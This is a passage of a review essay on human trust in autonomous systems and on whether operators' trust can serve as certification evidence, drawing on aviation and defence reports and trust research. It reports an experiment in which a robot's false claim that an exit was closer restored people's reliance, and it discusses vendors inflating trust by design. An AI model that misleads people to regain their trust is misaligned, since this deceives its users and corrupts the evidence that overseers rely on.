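# Calibrating Human Trust in Autonomous Systems and Using Trust Evidence in Certification

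## Certification of autonomous systems and the operator's place in it

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions in situations its designers did not fully specify, with limited human control. Drones that plan their own routes, self-driving vehicles and software agents all fit this description to some degree. Before such a machine goes into service, an official or body called the certifying authority decides whether people may use it, for what purposes and within what limits. This decision is called certification. Once the machine is in service, its operators, the people who use it, supervise it or work beside it, decide for themselves how much to rely on it. Safety depends partly on whether they rely on it too much, too little or about the right amount. The authority and the operators judge the same machine from different evidence, which raises the question of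 whether either can learn from the other.

*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) defines certification as the comprehensive evaluation of a process, system, product, event or skill, typically against an existing norm or standard. This definition covers people as well as machines, as does aviation practice. According to *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a report by a US expert committee of the National Research Council, certification alone does not entitle an aircraft to fly in US airspace. The company that operates it may also need a certificate, and the pilot must have one, whether on board or on the ground. Approvals also carry limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation authority, confined the first commercial drone operations it approved to remote Arctic airspace. Other officials approve military systems.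 According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), three senior US defence officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before it is fielded.

### What the authority weighs

An authority mostly judges evidence that the developer has assembled. Requirements state what the system must do and how well. Hazard analysis identifies which failures could kill someone or cost a great deal. Design assurance shows that the developers worked in a way that keeps errors out, and tests show how the finished product behaves. Lyons and colleagues explain that the assessed criticality of a failure largely determines how much other evidence the developer must produce.

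Design assurance for software can be strict. The coding standard for the Joint Strike Fighter, a US combat aircraft, forbids routines that call themselves, variables without a meaningful starting value, and code that the program cannot initially reach. These rules make a program easier to predict. Some military and civil safety standards go further and imply that safety-critical software must be deterministic, meaning that a given input always produces the same output.

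Most of this work distinguishes verification, which assures that a product meets its specification, from validation, which assures that it fulfils its intended purpose. For example, the specification for a small survey drone might require it to turn round within two seconds of losing its radio link and fly back to its take-off point. Engineers verify this by cutting the link many times and timing the turn. Then a customer launches the drone from a moving ship. When the link drops, the drone follows the specification and comes down in the water where the ship was an hour earlier. The drone passed verification but failed validation because the specification was wrong for this use. The National Research Council notes that the body that sets the specification usually does the verifying, while the prospective user, or someone who thoroughly understands the user's needs, does the validating, so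 users had a role in this method long before anyone proposed measuring their trust.

Physics makes testing manageable for most of an aircraft. An engineer who knows how a wing bends under its heaviest design load can infer a good deal about lighter loads, so a few tests can represent many conditions. Engineers can infer much less from a few tests of software, because a tiny change of input can send a program down a different branch. DO-178B, the FAA guidance that the National Research Council describes, therefore leads developers to examine and test every logic path. The council's committee called this approach laborious and concluded that it would not scale to the most complex autonomous software.

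### Why decision-making software strains the method

Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, list four difficulties identified by a US Defense Department working group: the explosion in the number of states, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour, and communication between humans and machines. They add that none of these is unique to autonomy, but autonomy makes them worse.

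A controller that reads forty yes-or-no signals can face 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a rig running a thousand tests a second would need about 35 years to try them all. With ten more signals, it would need more than 35,000 years. These figures cover only the signals at a single moment, whereas a system with a memory also responds to the order of past events. In the US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, wrote that testers could not hope to cover "more than an insignificantly small fraction" of the possible inputs to a highly autonomous system. He concluded that, by the methods of the day, such systems were unverifiable and, in all but comparatively trivial uses, uncertifiable. Speaking to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called testing every possibility the "brute force" method and ruled it out.

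The number of possible cases doesn't by itself make testing inadequate, since engineers don't test a wing at every load either. Testing a sample works only if a passed case is evidence about similar untested cases, and opinions differ on whether it is. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, proposed a substitute for exhaustive testing. Developers would run thousands of simulated cases, measure performance statistically, and then test the real system at the extremes of its range to check that the simulation matches. The board reported that makers of commercial systems had used this approach successfully. The National Research Council, however, thought that even a statistical evaluation might not be adequate for autonomous systems. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable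 Autonomous Systems*, look instead to automated verification, which includes mathematical proof by software tools. A proof can cover every state of a model without running any of them, but it holds only for the properties somebody specified and only if the surroundings behave as the model assumes.

A traditional test programme repeats a test, measures the response and compares it with a written specification. A system that makes its own decisions has to be free to reach its goal in ways that testers cannot script beforehand. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes US military test ranges as badly suited to testing such systems. Range safety staff confined an unmanned vehicle to a scripted path. If it left the path, they often aborted the test, even though a tester would most want to study that departure. In many cases the termination system damaged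 or destroyed the vehicle.

Emergent behaviour arises when parts interact and does not appear in any part alone. According to Lyons and colleagues, testers usually examine each software component in isolation and leave the interactions to later, integrated tests. The interacting parts can include people. The Defense Science Board noted in 2016 that many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s happened when the crew and the flight management computer had different goals. For example, the crew might be trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the computer was carrying out a go-around, the manoeuvre for abandoning a landing. Testing the computer alone might have missed this conflict, because the computer could have been working as designed.

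Some systems also change after approval. The National Research Council distinguishes nondeterminism from adaptation, two properties that people often confuse. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to the same input, so a tester cannot count on repeating a result. An adaptive system learns from experience, so its response to the same input shifts over time. Adaptation is harder for an authority to deal with, because after a few years of service the system no longer behaves quite as it did when it passed the tests. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2016 that such systems "will outgrow their initial verification and validation". Tate and colleagues suspect that testing them may never end, and suggest periodic recertification.

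### The human backstop

Tests never cover every situation, so conventional approval usually relies on a person to handle the rest. Lyons and colleagues write that airworthiness certification in civil aviation relies heavily on the human pilot to deal with risks that arise in untested and uncertain environments. This also applies to drones, whose pilots are on the ground. The National Research Council found the same assumption throughout the US safety rules of 2014, which implicitly placed all the "system intelligence" in pilots and air traffic controllers and made the pilot solely responsible for how the onboard automation was used. Under that assumption, it was reasonable to assess the aircraft and the crew separately. When the machine and the human share decisions, separate assessments are no longer enough to judge the two together.

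Passengers seem to hold a similar view. In a 2011 survey that the committee cites, 8 percent of the public supported autonomous passenger flights with no pilot on board. Support rose to 77 percent when a pilot would be on board and could intervene in an emergency.

Approval of an autonomous system can depend heavily on how reliably its operator catches errors. In a hypothetical case, the machine makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the operator catches 99 of every 100 such errors, so the two together fail dangerously once in a million hours. If the operator catches only 90 of every 100, they fail once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often, although the machine is unchanged. A safety claim that counts on human intervention therefore includes a claim about human behaviour, which often nobody has written down. The National Research Council reported that the certification community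 had not yet worked out quantitative levels of reliability, or how to divide them between hardware, software and pilots.

Findings about operators give some reason to worry about the unwritten claim. An FAA working group quoted by the committee observed that pilots frequently mitigate risks and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". The same group found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Manual skills fade without practice, and some automated flight systems fail gradually, with no obvious sign that anything is wrong. In 2016 the Defense Science Board considered it well documented that people busy with one task often cannot suddenly take over another and diagnose a complex fault. These findings also suggest that the fixed catch rate in the example above is too optimistic. An operator is probably least ready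 for a rare failure after a long run of good performance, and most failures of a highly reliable machine are of that kind.

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Many systems will still have a supervisor who can intervene at least some of the time. If contact is intermittent, the supervisor cannot correct the machine during the gaps, so the certifying authority has to assess the machine both on its own and with its supervisor.

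### Where "certifiable trust" came from

The phrase "certifiable trust" goes back to Dahm's 2010 report for the US Air Force. Dahm described establishing "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" as "the single greatest technical barrier" to gaining military advantages from autonomy in the near to middle term. He also worried that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without such proof and gain capabilities that the United States was denying itself. He hardly considered operators' attitudes in this argument. Trust was to come through verification and validation, and "certifiable trust" meant roughly what engineers call assurance, the justified confidence of an authority that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Dahm thought it reasonable to expect reliable methods within about a decade. Fifteen years later, the Department of Defense guidebook offered testers a long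 list of methods but still named opaque software components, with unknown performance in untested scenarios, among the central problems.

Trust soon took on a second meaning, the operator's own attitude toward the system, which can be too low even when the system works. In 2012 the Defense Science Board listed operators' lack of trust as one of the obstacles to using unmanned systems that the armed forces already had. The Board recommended that test programmes look for ways to measure trust that an autonomous system will interact with its human supervisor as intended, and it asked for training that explicitly builds trust. These recommendations can conflict, because measurement could reveal that operators trust a system more than it deserves, and training meant to build trust would then make things worse.

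The National Research Council linked trust to certification most directly in 2014. It wrote that stakeholders will not trust an advanced adaptive or nondeterministic system unless it has gone through verification, validation and certification, but that these steps alone will not win their trust. It described trust as a perceived characteristic that people establish through evidence and experience, and it made stakeholder trust a separate research project. It also said that certifying bodies would themselves have to acquire and maintain trust in the judgements such systems make, and that they did not yet know how. In 2016 the Defense Science Board widened the group whose trust was at issue to include commanders, designers, testers, lawmakers and the American public. It also corrected the emphasis of its earlier report by calling for an "appropriate calibration" of trust and warning that both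 over-trust and under-trust lead people to misapply a system.

By 2017, when Lyons and colleagues used "certifiable trust" in their title and proposed including operators' trust in verification and validation, the phrase could mean either the authority's confidence in a machine or the operator's. The official reports do not show that the operator's confidence can support the authority's. The National Research Council addresses the reverse question, saying that a certificate will not by itself make people trust a machine, and leaves open whether their trust could help to earn the certificate. Operators do see things that tests miss, and approvals already depend on how operators behave. But large numbers of operators can be wrong about a machine, and some may trust it chiefly because an authority has approved it. Can an authority deciding whether people may use an autonomous system treat its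 operators' trust as evidence, and if so, evidence of what?

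## What trust means, and how it differs from trustworthiness, reliance and assurance

Whether an authority can use operators' trust as evidence depends on how "trust" is defined, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. In *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for people who test defence systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) note that the academic literature contains more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. Two older definitions dominate research on trust in AI, and Razin and Alexander add their own. An operator who counts as trusting a system under one of these three definitions may not under another.

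### Three definitions of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about people who work together, such as employees and managers. It defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, because she expects that person to do something that matters to her, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Neither of the other definitions mentions monitoring, and this clause fits supervised machines poorly. An operator who lets a drone land itself only because she can abort the landing at any moment shows little trust in this sense. The definition also covers only trust in parties who seem to act with a will of their own, which fits a colleague better than an autopilot. The paper distinguishes trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking the risk.

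*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extended the idea to machines. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's sense that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. The paper places this attitude in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can intervene, so an operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. If researchers defined trust as use, they could not distinguish operators who distrust the autopilot from those who are too busy to switch it on.

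Razin and Alexander describe trust as a cognitive state in which a person gives someone or something power over some of her goals, believing that she could not have achieved them better on her own. Trust in this sense depends partly on how she rates her own ability. Suppose a skilled pilot thinks a drone's automatic landing is good but her own is better. Lee and See would say that she trusts the drone, and that her self-confidence separately influences whether she uses it. By Razin and Alexander's definition, she does not trust it with the landing. A questionnaire based on Lee and See's definition could therefore give her a high trust score, and one based on Razin and Alexander's a low one. Razin and Alexander's wording also blurs the line between attitude and behaviour, because they call trust a state but giving away power sounds like an action.

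Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, show how the two older definitions fit together. A person weighs her attitude toward the machine against the risks she sees in the situation, including the risk of not using it, and so becomes willing or unwilling to depend on it. A driver may think well of her navigation system and still take her usual road, because she expects that road to get her to work on time. The attitude is more useful to an authority that wants to learn about the machine, since willingness also depends on what the operator thinks of her alternatives. This favours Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude.

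### Reliance, trustworthiness and assurance

Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act, or following its output, whatever one thinks of it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, adopt the philosopher Goldberg's definition, in which relying on something to do a job means acting on the supposition that it will do it. A person can therefore rely on a system while doubting that it will do the job.

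Trust and reliance often diverge. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens et al., 2026) reviews studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally on advice from either. What operators say about a system and records of how they use it are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

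Trustworthiness belongs to the system, though psychologists often use the word for the qualities that people perceive in it. Everett and colleagues point out that the perceived and the actual kind can come apart in both directions. An authority needs the actual kind. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research body, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

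1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The humans intended to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

Any test programme checks whether a machine does its job and avoids harm. The condition about correct use is less familiar, and nobody can establish it by examining the machine alone. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at watching a task they have no part in, so such a car cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time.

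Tate's other example is AI systems that interpret medical images. They helped physicians find more cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation Tate reports is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If that is right, an authority has a problem with its evidence about operators as well as its evidence about the machine, because operators who use a system correctly during a trial may not do so in service.

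In discussing measurement, Razin and Alexander draw on Tate's list but keep only two conditions, that the system can fulfil its users' goals when deployed correctly and that its intended operators can deploy it correctly. They omit his condition about undesirable behaviour, which is most of what a safety authority asks about. They add that trustworthiness changes with the goals, the surroundings and the level of risk. A drone that is trustworthy for photographing crops may be untrustworthy for carrying blood samples over a city.

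Assurance is the authority's justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness. Tate says the amount of assurance an authority needs before it authorises a use depends on the risks and benefits. The authority's confidence counts as assurance only if the evidence supports it, but an operator's trust needs no evidence and could come from an advertisement. A trustworthy system can also lack assurance. Tate compares machine learning today with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could hold.

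### Where the four come apart

A sergeant may think her unit's supply drone chooses bad landing sites but use it every day because her commander orders her to. She relies on it without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe the same pattern in offices, where an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any misconduct, or because she has no alternative. In the drone's log, the sergeant's flights may look the same as those of someone who trusts it, so an authority that measured trust by hours of use would partly be counting hours that were ordered. Her distrust might still be worth hearing about, since she may have watched landings that no tester saw, but it might also be unfounded. The authority would have to ask for her reasons, because the log does not contain them.

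Suppose an operator trusts a survey drone because it has a calm voice and a familiar brand name. The drone happens to be excellent, so her trust matches its quality and she relies on it without trouble. But she would have trusted a bad drone with the same voice and brand just as much, so her trust does not help the authority tell a good drone from a bad one. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Durán and Pozzi think it very likely that her patients trusted her as a competent professional. Patients of a qualified psychiatrist would have trusted on much the same grounds. If people's reasons for trusting have no connection with quality, their trust is not evidence of quality, however many people share it and however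 long it lasts.

In heavy gusts, a delivery drone hands control to its pilot with two seconds' warning, as its designers specified, but no pilot can take over that quickly. Every part of the machine works as designed, yet the system is untrustworthy by Tate's definition because the people intended to work with it cannot use it correctly. An engineering analysis of the machine alone would miss this flaw. A survey of the pilots' trust would also miss it if gusts were rare and most of the pilots had never experienced a handover. The authority would learn most by watching pilots attempt the takeover.

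In this case, evidence of what operators can do is useful, and evidence of their attitude adds little. Their attitude matters elsewhere because it affects whether they use a system correctly. Tate observes that a machine is no use if people ignore it or switch it off, and that a human-machine team performs worse when the humans misjudge which tasks the machine can handle. An operator's trust can therefore help make a system trustworthy or untrustworthy in Tate's sense, even if it gives an authority no evidence about the machine itself.

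### Why designers cannot build trust in

Tate developed these definitions partly in reaction to the slogan that trust should be built into autonomous systems. The chief technology officer of GE Digital had written that the potential of such systems would not matter "unless you have built-in trust", and the head of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had called for a national AI strategy that worked by "building in trust". Tate objects that there is no single thing to build. His example is a 2020 proposal that Pentagon testing should build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. The commander needs assurance, while the operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on the interface, training and familarity as well as on test results. Congress wants a justification for the money, and the public wants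 to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits. Evidence that satisfies one of these audiences may not matter to another.

When American Airlines returned the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX to service, for example, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate thinks that the public might well take this into account in judging the aircraft, but that it was irrelevant to regulators.

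The safe landing showed almost nothing about the aircraft's safety. Even if a fault brought down one flight in 100,000, the relatives would have had a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of landing safely. Their presence on board was better evidence, since pilots know a good deal about aircraft and presumably would not endanger their families. But the crew probably got much of their confidence from the regulator's decision to let the aircraft fly again, so a regulator who took that confidence as support for the decision would largely be counting its own opinion as evidence.

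Tate argues that even for a single audience, designers cannot build trust into a system the way a watchmaker builds accuracy into a watch, because people form trust themselves, partly in response to things outside the design. Developers therefore have to work out by trial and error, together with customers and users, which ways of operating a system and which forms of transparency lead people to trust it appropriately. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews that fit this view. Seven people who develop AI for decision-making and seven people affected by such decisions took part, and the study found that other people influenced trust in these systems more than the systems' own features did. However, fourteen interviewees, recruited partly from among the researchers' colleagues and friends, are too few to settle the matter.

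Design can affect trust in predictable ways, and Tate's argument would go too far if it denied this. Razin and Alexander describe how technology companies use findings from trust research in persuasive design, for example through emotional triggers, to hold people's attention. They add that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust. Tate says that developers must settle the machine's side of the interaction at design time, because later changes to training or displays generally cannot repair it. His case is strongest as a claim about appropriate trust, which no designer can guarantee alone. Undeserved trust seems easier to produce. This should worry an authority considering trust as evidence, because a developer who can make operators trust a machine more without improving it can also make the evidence look better.

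### Trust in machines, or only reliance

Some philosophers think that all this talk of trusting machines rests on a mistake. As Durán and Pozzi explain, philosophers usually analyse trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. The difference shows when things go wrong. A friend who reveals a secret has betrayed someone, and an apology is in order, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a light bulb. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues set out the reasoning behind this kind of objection:

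1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations toward the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motivations, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The argument implies that the words "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" don't apply to AI systems, just as colours don't apply to numbers. A practical worry often accompanies this argument. Durán and Pozzi cite Bryson, who argues that companies could escape blame for their software by treating it as the responsible party.

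One way to answer is to attribute a little agency to machines. Starke and colleagues compare AI with the Berlin key, which its owner cannot remove from the lock without locking the door, so the key itself helps keep the house secure. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations that go with trust, such as responsibility. Ferrario and colleagues give an account of trust that doesn't require machines to have agency. In their account, a physician merely relies on a diagnostic system while she still checks its performance, and begins to trust it when she stops checking. But people rely on lamps without monitoring them, so it is unclear why ceasing to monitor something should turn reliance into trust.

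Other philosophers assign the moral part of trust to the people behind the machine. In Nickel's account, a physician gives an AI system some of her authority and expects it to work as it should, while its developers are obliged to make it work. Sutrop holds that people who speak of trusting AI are really trusting those who develop, deploy and use it. This view fits ordinary products well but learning systems less well, because, as Durán and Pozzi note, developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do.

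Zanotti and colleagues begin by asking what the idea of trustworthy AI is for. They argue that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a shared core. Both require more than reliability, and both matter when someone is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. For AI, the additional requirements include fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They mention skin-cancer software that performed significantly worse on dark skin, a failure that a good average score could hide. This account is workable, though Metzinger could reply that "reliable and fair" describes such properties without mentioning trust. Zanotti and colleagues accept that another word could be used, but they prefer to keep "trust" because of what the two notions share.

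Most of the certification question does not depend on whether machines are the kind of thing that can be trusted. Even if they are not, operators have an attitude toward them that affects whether they intervene, and researchers can measure that attitude under another name. Everett and colleagues make a similar point about psychology and cite a study in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Tate's conditions for trustworthiness do not mention motives, so a certification authority can apply them without taking a side in this dispute. The authority must also decide who will answer for a failure, whether or not operators speak of trusting the machine.

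The dispute affects how an authority should interpret operators' answers about trust. If Sutrop is right, an operator who says she trusts a drone may be expressing confidence in its manufacturer, or in the authority that approved it, and her answer is then weak evidence about the drone. If Ferrario is right that trusting a machine means no longer monitoring it, high trust would be evidence against the safety claim in any approval that relies on a human supervisor to catch errors. By Lee and See's definition, a supervisor can trust the machine and still monitor it, so an authority would need to ask about her trust and check separately whether she is still monitoring.

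## How operators come to trust or distrust a system

An operator's trust can help an authority judge a machine only if that trust depends on how well the machine works. Lee and See define trust in automation as an attitude and describe how people form it. In their model, an operator takes in information about a system, forms a judgement, decides whether to rely on the system, and learns from what she sees next.

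### What operators know and how they judge it

Lee and See distinguish information about performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, such as how often a drone has landed where it should. Process is how it works, such as finding flat ground by comparing camera images. Purpose is why the designers built it, which matters if someone flies a farm drone over a city. Roughly the same qualities matter for trust between people, and Mayer and colleagues call them ability, integrity and benevolence.

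People use one kind of information about a system to infer another. An operator who understands the drone's camera can expect trouble over a lake without having flown there. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be steadier. An operator who knows only that the drone has landed well fifty times has little basis for judging it after one bad landing, but if she also knows that low sun blinds the camera, she can keep trusting the drone on cloudy days.

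Muir argued that trust in machines grows in a fixed order, from observed performance through dependability to faith. Her later experiment with Moray found the reverse. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with faith and only later judged how dependable and predictable it was. Lee and See conclude that people use whatever information they have. A new operator may have little more than the manufacturer's account of what the machine is for, so her trust at that stage reflects that account more than the machine's performance.

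Lee and See describe three routes from information to judgement. On the analytic route, the operator reasons from evidence, perhaps by estimating a failure rate from the log. On the analogical route, she puts the system in a category she already trusts, or relies on what other people say about it. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the delay. On the affective route, the operator's feelings shape her judgement. A plant worker who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire felt uncomfortable when computerisation took those cues away. In a gambling experiment, healthy participants showed a stress response in their skin and began to avoid risky choices before they consciously recognised the risk.

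According to Lee and See, feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. An operator who explains why she trusts a machine may therefore give reasons that had little to do with her trust. An authority that asks for her reasons should check them against what she has seen the machine do.

### Why an unused system cannot win trust back

Whether operators rely on a system determines much of what they see next. Suppose a plant operator switches off an automatic pump controller after several faults and runs the pump by hand. Engineers then repair the controller. Her distrust was justified before the repair, but every reading on her display now results from her own actions, so she cannot see that the controller has improved. In a 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, John Lee and Neville Moray found that trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable.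 Lee and See suggest that the difficulty of noticing improvements in automation that is switched off may be one reason.

The problem is less serious when a system only supplies information. If software marks possible targets on a screen, a sceptic can ignore the marks, search for herself and still notice how often they were right. She can't judge a pump controller this way, because it has to be running before anyone can see how well it works.

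High trust also limits what operators see, because they may check the system less often, miss its occasional faults and so come to trust it even more. An authority that surveys operators could therefore hear from sceptics whose distrust comes from an older version and from enthusiasts who missed the current version's faults.

Self-confidence affects the loop too. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one, presumably because they had a good alternative. That response is sensible, but self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

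### Differences between people and situations

In a 2015 review of 127 studies, Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload, risk and the operator's mood. Learned trust comes from experience with the system itself or with similar ones. These layers help explain why operators can disagree about the same machine, and why an operator's trust can change during a flight.

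The layers are visible in a study of a small aeroplane that can fly itself with or without a pilot on board. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reanalysed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings of their own flights and estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. When the needed level exceeded their trust, a human took over. The needed level rose during take-off and was highest during landing, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. In cruise, the aircraft always held its path more precisely than the pilot, and trust slowly grew. Earlier experience with ordinary autopilots probably raised the crew's trust and expectations.

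While taxiing, the test pilot sometimes took over only because he found the machine's driving too gentle. Counting every takeover as distrust would therefore misclassify his impatience. The study can't establish that trust caused the crew's behaviour, because the five participants estimated their trust afterwards, partly from the number and timing of the takeovers. Five of the seven authors work for the company that develops the system.

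In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues published a meta-analysis of trust in robots, which pooled the results of many studies, and they later updated it. Wang and colleagues cite both versions, among other work, as evidence that several factors have statistically significant effects on trust: the operator's expertise and demographics, the machine's reliability and resemblance to a human, and the difficulty and risk of the task. Such effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they can still be small. The machine's performance is among the most consistent predictors of trust in this literature. This is encouraging for certification, but an authority would have to separate the influence of performance from that of the other factors.

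Some people expect automation to work perfectly and regard it as useless if it doesn't, a belief that psychologists call the perfect automation schema. Someone with this belief may trust a new machine highly but abandon it after one error, though she would forgive a colleague the same error because she never expected a colleague to be perfect. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect performance stopped using automation once they found it imperfect. People in this research also rejected automated aids more often than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

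### A simple rule for gains and losses

A small calculation shows how successes and failures might together affect trust. Let T be an operator's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. A success raises T by a(1 − T), a fixed fraction of the distance to full trust, and a failure lowers it by bT, a fixed fraction of its current value. For illustration, let a = 0.05 and b = 0.3, and let T start at 0.5.

After n successes in a row, trust is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × 0.95^n, so twenty successes bring it to about 0.82. One failure then multiplies trust by 0.7, leaving about 0.57. Getting back to 0.82 takes about 17 more successes.

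The rule also implies a long-run level. If the system fails with probability p, expected gains and losses balance when (1 − p)a(1 − T) = pbT, which gives

T = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + pb].

For a system that fails one time in ten, trust hovers around 0.6. If a and b were equal, it would hover around 0.9, the system's actual success rate. If an operator reacts more strongly to failures than to successes, her trust therefore settles well below the success rate, however long she uses the system. This may be reasonable if failures are very harmful, because T measures an attitude and not a probability.

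Suppose that operators switch the system off when their trust falls below 0.5. Two operators start at 0.75 and 0.70, and both see a failure on the first day. One drops to 0.525, keeps using the system and reaches about 0.83 after twenty successes. The other drops to 0.49, switches the system off and stays at 0.49 however good the system becomes. Lee and See describe the same pattern in experiments, where small differences in initial trust may help explain why some people settle into fully automatic control and others into fully manual.

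In 1994, Lee and Moray published a model fitted to operators' behaviour in a simulated plant. In their model, a fault affects trust most strongly at once, and the effect then fades exponentially. The equation accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Trust recovers in the same pattern under the illustrative rule, because each success closes 5 percent of the remaining gap. Experiments also support the rule's greater weight on failures, since trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour.

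The rule wrongly treats all failures alike. Muir and Moray found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can learn to correct for a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high, and their trust can recover while the fault remains. The rule also gives too little weight to early experience. Under the rule, only about 5 percent of the initial gap is left after sixty consecutive successes. In experiments, however, people who first met an unreliable system still trusted and used it less after it had improved. Some studies found that trust collapses once reliability falls below a certain point, but their estimates range from 60 to 90 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that lists of trust factors still could not yield detailed quantitative predictions. An authority could not use any of these models to calculate how much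 operators ought to trust a particular drone.

### Apologies, promises and their timing

A machine's designers can try to restore trust with words. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) tested this in a virtual office with volunteers recruited online. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route through another room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out, either by following the robot to an unmarked exit or by following signs to a marked exit about equally far away. In the emergency, 71 percent of participants followed the robot if it had taken the direct route earlier, but only 24 percent did if it had taken the roundabout one.

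In other groups, the robot took the roundabout route and then displayed either an apology for the delay or a promise to be a better guide, on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency. A further group saw the message "This exit is closer" during the emergency. When shown during the emergency, all three messages raised the share of people who followed the robot close to the share among those it had led by the direct route. Neither the apology nor the promise had a statistically significant effect when it came straight after the mistake. The experimenters suggest that a promise about "this time" is more convincing than one about a "next time" that may not happen.

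The evidence on timing is weaker than the title suggests. Late promises worked significantly better than early ones, but the difference between late and early apologies was not significant in the 68 people who received one or the other. The robot gave the information about the exit only during the emergency, so the experiment could not test whether the timing of that information mattered. The analysis also left out the 29 percent of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply to people who noticed and remembered it. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) later wrote in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* that the success of a repair statement strongly depends on its timing, but the earlier data support this only for promises.

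The messages restored reliance without improving the robot. "This exit is closer" was not true, since the two exits were about equally far away, but participants did not check. They could easily refuse to follow the robot, because a marked exit was nearby, and nobody was in real danger. Even so, if operators return to a system after a failure, a certification authority needs to know whether engineers fixed the fault or only added a well-timed apology.

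### F-16 pilots and a system that takes control

The longest field study of trust described here concerns a system that takes control from its operator. For decades, F-16 pilots died by flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they were disoriented or had lost consciousness. An Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers added six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots often ignored them or switched them off because they seemed to come too early.

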